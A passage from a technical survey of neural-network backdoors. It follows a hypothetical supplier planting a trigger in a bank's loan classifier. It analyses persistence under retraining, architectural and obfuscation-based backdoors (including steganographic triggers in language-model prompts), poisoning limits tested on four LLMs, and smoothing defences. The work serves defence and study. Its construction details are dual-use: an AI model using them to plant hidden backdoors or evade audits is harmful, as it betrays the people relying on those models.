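If the copies give graded scores between 0 and 1 and a smooth S-shaped curve replaces the final threshold, gradients can pass. The slope at a sum of 3 is about 0.15 with a gentle curve and about 0.000003 with one ten times as steep. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that one could extend their definition to gradients close to zero, and the steep version might then qualify. But many training methods scale each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so they can turn a tiny, steady gradient into a step of ordinary size, which they can't do with a gradient of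 exactly zero.

The copies give no protection once gradients reach them. All three start out identical and see the same inputs, so they receive the same gradient and change in the same way. A majority vote can correct an error in one copy but not the same change in all three, so the tripled network trains much like a single one.

Even with hard thresholds, changes in two copies are enough to change the result of the vote. If one altered weight in each of two copies flips that copy's output from 1 to 0, the sum drops from 3 to 1 and an approval becomes a refusal. Gradient descent never makes these two changes, because the gradient measures the effect of each weight separately, and each effect is zero. Treatments that don't rely on the gradient of the error can make them.

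### Treatments that move weights anyway

Weight decay is the mildest of these treatments. Many training procedures add a penalty to the loss, such as λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, to keep weights small. The penalty depends directly on the weights, so its gradient with respect to a weight *w* is λ*w*, which is nonzero unless *w* is zero. "Every loss" in Theorem 5.7 must mean every loss computed from the network's outputs, since the proof applies the chain rule to those outputs.

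When no other gradient opposes it, weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If the thresholds shrink at the same rate, a hard gate keeps giving the same answers, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by the same positive number doesn't change whether it holds. But training software is often set not to decay thresholds, and then the final gate of *N′* fails as soon as its multipliers fall below 1/2. At 0.49, three approvals add up to 1.47, which is less than 3/2, so the classifier refuses everyone and the backdoor stops working along with the rest of the model.

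The bank's prospects are better if Snoogle used the plain signature backdoor. Training on the bank's records keeps restoring the ordinary weights to useful values but not the weights of the signature check, so decay can shrink those. If each step removes 0.001% of a weight, though, halving it takes about 69,000 steps, far more than a brief retraining would include.

Random noise works faster because it changes all the weights at once. Suppose the noise makes each copy give the wrong answer on some input with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong with probability

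3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For *p* = 0.1 this is 0.028, so the copies correct most of the damage, but at *p* = 0.5 it is 0.5 and they correct none. The bank would want noise strong enough to break the signature check but weak enough for the ordinary classifier to recover. Whether such a level exists depends on how much slack Snoogle has left in the check's gates.

If the noise does break the check, the zero gradient helps the bank. Retraining on clean records repairs the ordinary classifier, but it can't repair the check, which gets no gradient from those records. A broken check might instead start accepting ordinary applications. Those errors would produce a gradient, and retraining could then suppress the check.

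Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to contribute little. The last unit of the signature check outputs zero on every clean record, so a bank that deletes units with no activity on its own data would disconnect the check without losing any accuracy on that data. Tripling the network would not prevent this, because the unit is equally inactive in all three copies. Deleting one whole copy would achieve nothing, because the other two still give a sum of 2 or 0. Pruning by the size of the weights could miss the check, since its weights may be large.

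Re-initialisation replaces weights with random numbers. Re-initialising the whole network erases the check and everything else, so the bank has to pay for full training again. Resetting only the last layer costs less but is less certain to work. The new weight that carries the check's output receives no gradient from clean records, so it keeps its random starting value. A signed application could then push the verdict in either direction.

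The bank might not need any of these treatments if it looks at the model's layout. An inspector who has the weights can find a plain signature check, and the tripled version is even easier to spot. It has three identical blocks, an extra layer, and about three times as many weights as one copy. Banks have legitimate reasons to let several models vote, but those models normally differ, and three identical ones are no more accurate than one. An inspector could discard two copies and the final gate. The remaining copy would still contain the backdoor, but the bank could then treat it like any other suspect model.

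### Backdoors that hide in honest-looking weights

A more dangerous backdoor would survive retraining and be white-box undetectable, meaning no efficient test of the weights could reveal it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open how persistent their own white-box undetectable backdoors could be made.

The Fourier backdoor survives retraining when the bank retrains only the voting weights. The key *k* reverses the weighted vote whatever those weights are, so it still works however long the bank retrains them, provided that the votes on the applications don't end up too close to a tie.

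Retraining can weaken the backdoor if the bank also trains the random numbers *gᵢ*. The key works because each product ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a half-integer. If retraining changes *gᵢ* by Δᵢ, the product moves by ⟨Δᵢ, k⟩. Once it has moved by 1/2, the product is close to a whole number and adding the key hardly affects that feature.

How soon this happens depends on the bank's data. The error depends on *gᵢ* only through ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, so every step moves *gᵢ* in the direction of the training applications. If those applications have little in common with the key, the products hardly change. This too comes from analysis rather than experiment. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, which presents a working version of this backdoor, reports no test of it under further training. It describes such a test as requiring more experiments but no new theory. The test would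 train the model further and measure the key's effect and how well the backdoor is hidden after each pass.

It is easier to predict whether a backdoor will stay hidden after retraining than whether it will still work. Suppose an efficient test could detect the backdoor in Snoogle's classifier after retraining. The bank could then retrain any suspect classifier and apply the test. Together, the two steps would be an efficient test of the original classifier, which the proof rules out. So a bank that retrains would still not know whether the classifier had contained a backdoor or whether retraining had removed it.

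Later work covers a wider range of networks but has not settled the question. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a theorem for deep networks that applies to every efficient training procedure meeting certain conditions, one of which is that the first layer stays frozen. Their backdoor therefore persists through the bank's own fine-tuning if the whole training procedure, including that final step, meets those conditions. The theorem no longer applies if the bank trains the first layer.

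*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that its backdoors are white-box undetectable and non-replicable, but these properties don't imply persistence. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extends the ReLU backdoor to modern classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence of robustness to several post-training defences as empirical. There appears to be no published proof that a white-box undetectable backdoor survives retraining of every weight.

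### Backdoors in the architecture

All these backdoors disappear if the bank throws away Snoogle's weights and trains from scratch. But the bank may keep Snoogle's architecture, which can also contain a backdoor.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) builds a backdoor into the architecture of image classifiers. It adds a connection that carries the raw image past the trained layers to a step near the end of the network. There, fixed arithmetic that uses no trained weights detects the trigger, a small checkerboard. For each small patch of the image, it calculates one number that is large if the patch contains white pixels and another that is large if it contains black pixels, then multiplies them. The product is large for a checkerboard and close to zero for most other patches. The network adds this product to its internal values, where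 a large product outweighs everything the trained layers have calculated.

To test whether backdoors survive retraining, the researchers planted three in a classifier of everyday objects. One came from poisoned data, one from hand-edited weights and one from an altered architecture, and all had success rates above 90%. They then reset every weight and trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities, repeating the training 50 times. This removed the two backdoors stored in the weights, but the architectural one still cut accuracy roughly eightfold, to the level of random guessing, whenever the trigger was present.

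Another test used ordinary fine-tuning to adapt a classifier of German traffic signs to Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor vanished after one pass through the data and the poisoned one faded slowly, but the architectural one remained.

This first design slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. The attacker could make the model fail but couldn't choose a particular wrong answer, because the attacker doesn't know what the later weights will be. The model could also unlearn the backdoor. If the detector responds to ordinary images during training, it affects the error, and gradient descent can adjust other weights to cancel it. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automatic search to find backdoored architectures, the resulting backdoors had little effect, and fine-tuning removed almost all of them within a few passes. The exceptions responded only to values that never occur in real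 images, such as negative pixels. To survive retraining, an architectural backdoor must therefore stay inactive on clean data, as the signature check does.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, made the silence nearly complete. They built logic gates out of standard operations that have no trainable weights. Since such gates can be combined to compute any yes-or-no function of the input, the attacker can choose any pattern as the trigger. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. One version replaces the ordinary classifier *f* with

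f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

Without the trigger, this equals *f*(*x*). With the trigger, the output is zero whatever the weights are, so training can't prevent it. Even triggered examples contribute nothing to learning, because the factor 1 − *d*(*x*) also multiplies the gradient. Other versions force a wrong answer that the attacker chooses.

Langford and colleagues sorted such backdoors into 12 types, according to how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. They tested all of them on a standard image classifier. Every type had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy. The median slowdown was 5.4%, although one type made the model more than a hundred times slower. When the researchers trained clean and backdoored versions from the same random starting point, the final weights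 were identical down to the last bit, so a test that examines only the weights cannot find such a backdoor.

The evidence comes mostly from small image classifiers, but the proof that the backdoor survives retraining is based on the formula and doesn't depend on the model's size. The proof assumes that the user keeps the architecture and that the detector almost never fires by mistake.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) adapts architectural backdoors to language models that process several users' requests together. The altered architecture lets information pass between requests that should stay separate, so one user can read or control what another receives.

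Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, alter models that handle both images and text. If a detector *T*(*x*) finds the trigger, the model adds a fixed list of numbers **s** to its internal values at one layer:

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + **s** T(x).

The attacker obtains **s** beforehand by comparing the model's average internal values on two sets of prompts, one with the desired content and one without. Adding **s** then shifts the model's answer towards that content.

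Clean fine-tuning gives **s** no gradient because *T*(*x*) is zero on every clean input. But this backdoor is probably less durable than the one Langford and colleagues built. The numbers in **s** are meaningful only for the model the attacker computed them from. Training from scratch would change what the internal values represent, so the shift the detector adds would have no predictable effect.

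### Finding an altered architecture

A buyer can defeat an architectural backdoor by building the network from a trusted published design and training it without the supplier's code. Buyers who want to keep the supplier's version have to inspect it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct route from the input to the output that bypasses the trained weights, and using automatic tools to look for components whose outputs always stay within the same bounds.

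People inspecting a model often miss the backdoor. In a study by Langford and colleagues, machine-learning practitioners flagged the backdoor as suspicious in 37% of cases. When they chose between two models without being warned, they preferred the backdoored one 33% of the time, and coding style influenced them more than the backdoor did. Language models were better than people at spotting the altered code. Comparing a model with its published design also produces false alarms, because widely used versions of the same network differ in small, harmless ways.

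Repair is harder to assess than detection. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, finds no mainstream benchmark with full labels for the malicious parts of an architecture. Without one, a researcher who removes a suspicious component has no standard way to check that the whole backdoor is gone. Briglia and colleagues propose an audit that examines both the model's executable logic and the path its internal values take as it runs, because a buyer who checks only the weights would miss the backdoor.

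## Can a cryptographic trigger be built into a language model?

Snoogle's signature backdoor hides a digital signature in the last digits of the numbers in a loan application. Text has no equivalent of those digits, because a language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and anyone who compares two prompts can see that a token has changed.

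The output also differs from a classifier's, which is a single label that a trigger can change. Most language models are transformers, networks that take in the text so far and return a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A backdoor can therefore control a whole answer, but it has to detect its trigger again for each token as the text grows.

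A prompt has more room for a signature than a loan form with five fields, though perhaps not enough. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra tested the signature schemes Ed25519, which produces 512-bit signatures, and Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and produces signatures of about 19,000 bits. An attacker could hide one bit in each word by spelling the word correctly for a 0 and wrongly for a 1. An Ed25519 signature would then take 512 words, about half of them misspelt, and a Dilithium2 signature would take about forty pages.

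The signature must also match the text it signs. In a loan application, the signature and the data it signs occupy separate digits, but encoding a signature by misspelling words changes the prompt, so a signature on the original prompt would normally be invalid for the altered one.

### What obfuscation promises

Even if a signature fits into the prompt, a buyer with the weights could find the circuit that checks it. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues hide the circuit with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand.

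Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond what its user could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is the weaker, workable notion that their result did not rule out.

Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, explain that iO must make any two equivalent programs of the same size and running time look alike to every efficient test. Programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. For circuits,

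if C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x, and C₀ and C₁ are the same size, then iO(C₀) ≈ iO(C₁),

where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart by more than a negligible margin. For example, one loan program might approve a customer whose income is at least three times the repayments, while another refuses a customer whose income is less than that. After obfuscation, nobody could efficiently tell which of the two the programmer wrote.

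*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that an obfuscator could list every circuit of the original's size that computes the same function and output the first one in a fixed order. It would turn all equivalent circuits of the same size into the same circuit, so the result couldn't reveal which one it started from. The search would take far too long for any useful program, and cryptographers have spent two decades looking for an efficient substitute.

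### A password that may not exist

The guarantee covers only equivalent programs, and a backdoored classifier isn't equivalent to a clean one because the two disagree on triggered applications. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator (PRG), which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient test can distinguish its outputs from truly random strings.

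Snoogle first converts its trained classifier into a circuit *C* of AND, OR and NOT gates. It then picks a secret seed *s\**, computes *r* = PRG(*s\**) and writes *r* into the circuit. The backdoored circuit *C̃* splits an application into its leading digits *w* and its trailing digits, which hold a possible seed *s* and a possible signature σ:

C̃(w, s, σ) = the attacker's verdict  if PRG(s) = r and Verify accepts σ as a signature of w;

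C̃(w, s, σ) = C(w)  otherwise.

Snoogle obfuscates this circuit and converts the result back into a neural network. An honest company would do the same to *C* itself.

To prove that nobody can tell the two networks apart, Kalavasis and colleagues introduce a third circuit, which is the same as Snoogle's except that *r* is a truly random string. An efficient test that could tell this circuit from Snoogle's after obfuscation would break the generator. Someone with a string of unknown origin could use it as *r* in the circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and run the test to learn whether the string came from the generator.

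The third circuit is also almost certainly equivalent to the clean one. With a 128-bit seed, the generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that some seed produces a randomly chosen *r* is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If no seed does, the backdoor can never activate, and iO guarantees that the third circuit and the clean one look alike. Since Snoogle's circuit looks like the third, it also looks like the clean one.

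The definition of iO requires circuits of equal size, so the honest company must pad its circuit with idle gates to match the size of a backdoored one. The published proof leaves this step implicit.

If the seed alone were enough, anyone who saw it once could reuse it like a password, so the circuit also requires a signature. But every cleaned application still has the same seed in the same place, and a bank that compared the last digits of its applications might notice the repetition.

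The theorem for classifiers assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and that the classifier's output doesn't change too abruptly with its input. Cryptographers have good reason to believe the first two assumptions. The theorem also assumes that honest companies obfuscate their models before release, which is harder to accept. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to do this because it protects trade secrets and private training data. But a bank can refuse to buy a model it can't inspect, and would probably struggle to fine-tune a network that implements an obfuscated circuit.

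### What changes for language models

The language-model version puts two complete models, one honest and one malicious, into one circuit. The circuit outputs the honest model's response unless the prompt contains the secret seed.

To hide the seed, Kalavasis and colleagues turn to steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. They assume a function σ that writes a secret *m* into a prompt *t*, and an inverse that reads it back:

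σ⁻¹(σ(t, m)) = m.

Here σ is a function, not a signature. The paper suggests that it could use spelling mistakes, but leaves building such a function to others. The formula requires only that the secret can be read back. In practice, an attacker would also need the altered prompt to look normal, and σ⁻¹ would have to keep recovering the seed as the model adds its own words to the text.

This version leaves out the signature. Kalavasis and colleagues find it unclear how to divide a prompt into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature, or even how to define non-replicability for text. They prove that the backdoor is white-box undetectable, assuming iO, one-way functions and a suitable σ, but they do not prove that it is non-replicable. Every triggered prompt contains the same seed, so someone who obtained one and worked out the encoding could trigger the backdoor with any other prompt.

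The trigger is also fragile. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that a second language model could correct the spelling before the prompt reaches the backdoored one, and that a little noise would corrupt the trailing digits in the classifier version. They expect modified attacks could get past these defenses.

### The cost of obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", mainly because nobody can yet obfuscate anything as large as a neural network this way. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, the size of obfuscated programs in one early line of work grew with roughly the eleventh power of the original program's size, which researchers later reduced to the fifth power. At the fifth power, ignoring constant factors, a program with 1,000 gates becomes one with 10¹⁵. A later method roughly doubles the program's size and adds a term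 that depends on the security level, the circuit's depth and the input length.

The methods are still not usable, despite their good growth rates. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes iO as "far from practical". It estimates that its design makes one step at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster, but this mainly reflects how slow the earlier methods were, and another step still takes up most of the running time. The security proof also relies on a new assumption that the paper introduces.

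PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a cryptography group trying to make iO practical, lists "≥64-bit obfuscation" among its aims for 2026 and describes itself as 10% complete. The 64 bits probably refer to the length of the input, in which case they would cover fewer than four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, at about 17 bits each. A circuit for a model with 7 billion parameters would need trillions of gates, because a single multiplication takes hundreds.

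### A working verifier outside the network

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a working signature backdoor without obfuscation. Their system runs an ordinary image classifier alongside a separate program that is not part of the trained weights. The program looks for a signature hidden in the image and, if it finds a valid one, replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong one.

The message and its signature were hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people can't see them. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 such values, enough for an Ed25519 signature but not for a Dilithium2 one. The larger images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, have room for either.

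| Images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with an invalid trigger | Accuracy with a valid trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

An invalid trigger here is a genuine signature in the wrong place. Shifting the signature by a single pixel was enough to disable the trigger. The attack assumes that images reach the system unprocessed, so ordinary resizing or compression would probably disable the trigger too.

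With a small classifier and the longer signature, the extra program took up to 25.8 times as long to extract the hidden data as the classifier took to classify the image. The program has to check every image for a signature, so a customer with only black-box access might notice the delay, even though the answers reveal nothing. The relative overhead shrinks as the classifier gets larger.

Ngo and colleagues use the same arrangement as a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a model's owner prove ownership. They show mathematically that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, as long as nobody changes the separate verifier program. The backdoor therefore survives if a customer fine-tunes the weights but keeps running the supplier's software. It is lost if the customer loads the weights into their own software. Ngo and colleagues concede that copying the model's behaviour into a new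 model also loses the verifier.

A similar program could check prompts sent to a language model, and users who reach the model through a company's website could not inspect that program. But the backdoor would then be in the service rather than in the model.

### Why poisoned labels can't install a secret check

A loan broker who can only tamper with training records can't write a circuit into the model's weights or add a program beside them. For him to plant a cryptographic trigger, the bank's own training would have to turn his records into a cryptographic check. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this can't happen if the secret enters training only through the labels.

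Kaneko describes the trigger condition as a function *V*, with *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution and labels each one according to *V*. For a language model, the attacker uses a response as the label, pairing each trigger with a chosen output and every other input with an ordinary answer.

The attacker may choose the distribution with *V* in mind and may run the training, so the result also applies to Snoogle if it installs its backdoor this way. But the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on *V*, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which Kaneko judges the backdoor.

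A cryptographic backdoor of this kind would have to meet two conditions. Efficient training must install *V* with few errors, and no efficient defender with labelled examples may find a function that closely matches *V*. Kaneko shows that the conditions contradict each other. Let *S* be a labelled sample, and let *B*(*M*, *x*) be 1 if model *M* gives the attacker's response to *x*. Then define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

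The function *h* trains a model on the sample and checks whether the model's backdoor fires on *x*. If the attack works, *h* predicts *V* and is wrong only when the backdoor misses a trigger or fires on an ordinary input, so its error rate is at most the larger of those two rates. A defender with a fresh labelled sample of the same size can run the same training and use the resulting model as a trigger detector.

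If no efficient method can learn *V* from examples, efficient training on poisoned labels can't install it, because that training would itself be such a method. Poisoning can therefore install only conditions that a defender could also learn.

Kaneko counts both kinds of error because a model that gave the attacker's response to every prompt would have a 100% attack success rate without having learned any condition. A secret key doesn't help the attacker either. If the key is in the prompt, including any standing instructions from the operator, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the same proof applies.

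The proof is short because its conclusion follows mostly from the definition, so its importance depends on how many real attacks fit that definition. Kaneko counts the usual attacks that pair triggers with false labels, as well as attacks that poison preference data (the ranked answers developers use to train chatbots).

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker fine-tuned a model to produce a fixed response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same original model, with the same number of labelled examples, to answer, yes or no, whether an input was a trigger.

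The inputs in the main experiment were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker chose 16 secret weights, and a list was a trigger if its weighted sum left a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

A small invented example shows why the hard version is difficult to learn. The list is 4, 7 and 2, the secret weights are 3, 1 and 6, and the weighted sum is divided by 10. The sum is 12 + 7 + 12 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the list isn't a trigger. Changing the 2 to a 3 raises the sum to 37 and the remainder to 7, which makes the list a trigger. Similar lists often get different labels, so a learner gets little help from comparing them.

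The table shows the range across the four models. Accuracy here is the average of two accuracies, one on triggers and one on non-triggers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Secret condition | Poisoned triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| One position | 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
| One position | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| One position | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
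| All 16 positions | 10 | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| All 16 positions | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The weights were secret in both versions, so secrecy alone didn't protect the trigger condition. In the hard version, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, because they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Llama-3-8B produced the attacker's response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of non-triggers, so its response rate on triggers wasn't evidence of even a weak backdoor.

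Another experiment used a more familiar kind of trigger, which required all of a set of one to ten fixed strings to appear in the prompt. With more strings, both the attacker and the defender needed more examples to reduce their error to 5%. The typical numbers they needed were either equal or one step apart on a scale where each step roughly tripled the number of examples.

Kaneko then tested a defender without correct labels. The defender used Piccolo, an existing method for guessing triggers from a model's behaviour, to propose inputs, and labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, it needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

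Kaneko also ran three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86% for sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for the word pattern, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks' designers had made these triggers hard for particular detectors to find, but a defender with enough examples could learn all three.

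The hard version uses lists of 16 numbers, which are far too short to test real cryptography. Kaneko claims only that the condition is hard for gradient-based training, so a specialised algorithm might still recover the weights. Such an algorithm would help the defender but not the attacker, who has to rely on what fine-tuning can learn.

### What the defender still needs

The defender in Kaneko's proof starts with labelled examples of triggers, but a bank that has just received a model has none. Kaneko suggests that they could come from red-teaming or from investigating an attack after it happens, though a rare trigger might not turn up in either. The Piccolo experiment shows that a defender can sometimes get examples from the model alone, but that this becomes harder as the trigger becomes more complex.

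The result concerns reconstruction, which means learning to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender who has done this can block triggers as they arrive, including new ones. Kaneko separates this from detecting that a model has a backdoor, eliciting a first trigger, and removing the behaviour from the model. The proof does not guarantee that a defender can do any of these. A bank with no example triggers could have a model whose backdoor is easy to learn in principle and still not know the backdoor exists.

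### Other ways into the model

An attacker who wants cryptographic protection has to get the secret into the model without using the labels. The Fourier backdoor uses the random numbers drawn for training, and the signature circuit goes directly into the weights. An attacker can also use the architecture. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer in 2024.

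These routes require control over how the model is built or trained, which Snoogle has but the broker doesn't. The broker's one remaining route is to use a secret key to compute the training inputs themselves, so that both the inputs and the labels carry information about the key. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover inputs optimised this way, because they come from a different distribution than the inputs on which the backdoor must work. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used them to gain cryptographic protection, but nobody appears to have proved this impossible.

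## When does smoothing fail to cancel a trigger?

Smoothing averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. Whether it cancels a trigger depends on the distance between the original application and the triggered one, not on how Snoogle planted the backdoor or how well it is hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues could therefore prove a guarantee in 2022 that holds for every model, including one that an attacker designed.

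### The theorem

Their Theorem 7.1 concerns models that output a score between −1 and 1 instead of a bare yes or no. The bank could approve any application that scores above zero. Let *h* be Snoogle's model and let *f\** be the ground truth, meaning the score each application ought to get. An application *x* is a list of *d* numbers. The smoothed model is

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t) over random noise t,

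where each of the *d* numbers in *t* comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The theorem has a robustness part and an accuracy part:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖,

error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d.

In the robustness part, *x* and *y* are any two applications, ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between them, and e√2 is about 3.84. If *y* is the triggered version of *x*, the left-hand side is how much the trigger changes the smoothed score, and doubling the noise halves the limit on that change.

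In the accuracy part, the error is the average gap between a model's score and the true score, *f\**. Moving an application by one unit of distance changes *f\** by at most *L*. The accuracy part also assumes that ordinary applications are spread evenly over some region.

The robustness part holds without any assumption about the model, the truth or the data. The accuracy part depends on how smooth the truth is, but the bank can check accuracy by running the smoothed model on its own records. If the bank is wrong about the smoothness, it will see poor accuracy.

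Nobody can compute the average exactly, but the bank can estimate it with a number of queries that doesn't depend on *d*. By the inequality that Goldwasser and colleagues use, about 1,060 noisy copies bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99% probability. Getting within 0.01 takes about 106,000 copies.

### Why the theorem is true

The noisy copies of *x* form a round cloud centred on *x*, and the noisy copies of *y* form an identical cloud centred on *y*. If the clouds overlap almost completely, both averages use nearly the same points with nearly the same weights. Since *h* never leaves the range from −1 to 1, the averages can differ by no more than the clouds do. If φ is the density of the noise, this means

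|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ ∫ |φ(s − x) − φ(s − y)| ds.

This step works for any *h*, however strangely it behaves between *x* and *y*.

The next step in the published proof is wrong because it omits the term 2⟨u, x − y⟩ when bounding ‖u + x − y‖² − ‖u‖² by ‖x − y‖². The theorem is still true, because the integral's exact value is below the stated bound.

The exact value depends only on *r* = ‖x − y‖/σ, the distance measured in units of the noise. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give the formula for the share of one cloud that lies outside its overlap with the other:

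2Φ(r/2) − 1.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *z*. The integral is twice this share, which is close to 0.8*r* for small *r*, so the smoothed score can change by about 0.8/σ per unit of distance, compared with 3.84/σ in the theorem.

The accuracy part has a simpler proof. Noise moves an application by at most σ√d on average, and the truth changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, so evaluating the model at noisy points adds an error of about Lσ√d. The factor of 2 allows for applications near the edge of the region, where noise can push the noisy copies outside it.

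### How large a trigger the guarantee covers

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a truth that changes very gradually, so that *L* is at most 1/d^(3/4). If the original error is ε, they set σ to ε × d^(1/4). The extra error is then at most 2ε, for a total of 3ε. The trigger can change the smoothed score by at most 1/4, provided that it moves the application by no more than

ε × d^(1/4) / (4√2 × e).

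Suppose ε is 0.05 and the input consists of bits, where flipping one bit moves the input by a distance of 1. For the guarantee to cover a single flip, d^(1/4) must be at least 4√2 × e / 0.05, or about 308, so the input must have at least about 9 billion bits.

With the exact overlap, a change of 1/4 in the score corresponds to *r* ≈ 0.315, so σ needs to be only about 3.2, and an input of about 16 million bits is enough. The limit improves by a factor of less than 5, but the required length falls by a factor of about 550 because σ grows only with the fourth root of *d*.

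| Numbers in the input (d) | Noise level σ | Distance covered by Theorem 7.1 | Distance covered by the exact overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 photograph) | 0.37 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 16 million | 3.2 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 9 billion | 15.4 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

Even the better figures hold only if the correct score changes unusually slowly. With 16 million numbers, it may change by no more than about 1/250,000 per unit of distance. A lending rule with a sharp income threshold doesn't meet the condition for any *L*, because the correct answer jumps at the threshold. The bank could still smooth such a model, but it would have to test how much accuracy this lost.

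A limit of 1/4 also protects only clear cases. A refused application with a smoothed score of −0.6 can't rise above −0.35. One with a score of −0.1 could reach 0.15, and the bank would approve it.

For models that output only a label, researchers usually calculate a separate radius for each input. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gets the winning label, that label stays the winner for every input within a distance of

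R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The radius is zero when 50% of the copies agree, 1.28σ when 90% agree, and 2.33σ when 99% agree. Adding noise increases σ, which enlarges the radius, but it also makes the copies disagree more, which lowers *p* and shrinks the radius.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) uses this formula to protect a backdoor rather than remove one. The owner of a model installs a trigger so that a stolen copy works poorly without it. Smoothing then makes it harder for the thief to find a small substitute for the trigger. The same formula applies because smoothing stabilises both wanted and unwanted answers.

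### Triggers that survive blurring

An attacker can respond by making the trigger larger than the radius. The bank then needs another way to notice the change to the application, and whether it succeeds depends on what the change looks like.

Most recent tests of sturdy image triggers use blurring instead of randomised smoothing. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the defender then queries the model once. Blurring offers no guarantee, but it removes fine detail, so it shows which triggers depend on it.

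*PASTA* (2026), a backdoor for transformer-based image classifiers, places its trigger in small patches of the image. Its designers tested two versions with two strengths of blur. The basic version used one random location for the trigger, and the stronger version used ten.

| Images | Version | Attack success, light blur | Attack success, heavier blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One random location | 86.72% | 22.85% |
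| CIFAR-10 | Ten random locations | 99.9% | 71.77% |
| Subset of ImageNet | One random location | 48.34% | 0.98% |
| Subset of ImageNet | Ten random locations | 99.61% | 3.91% |

The designers attribute the improvement to the additional locations, which make the trigger more likely to land where pixels withstand blurring. But on the ImageNet photographs, the heavier blur nearly eliminated the stronger version too, and clean accuracy changed by only 0.32%. A defender who tried only the light blur would have concluded that the stronger trigger was almost immune.

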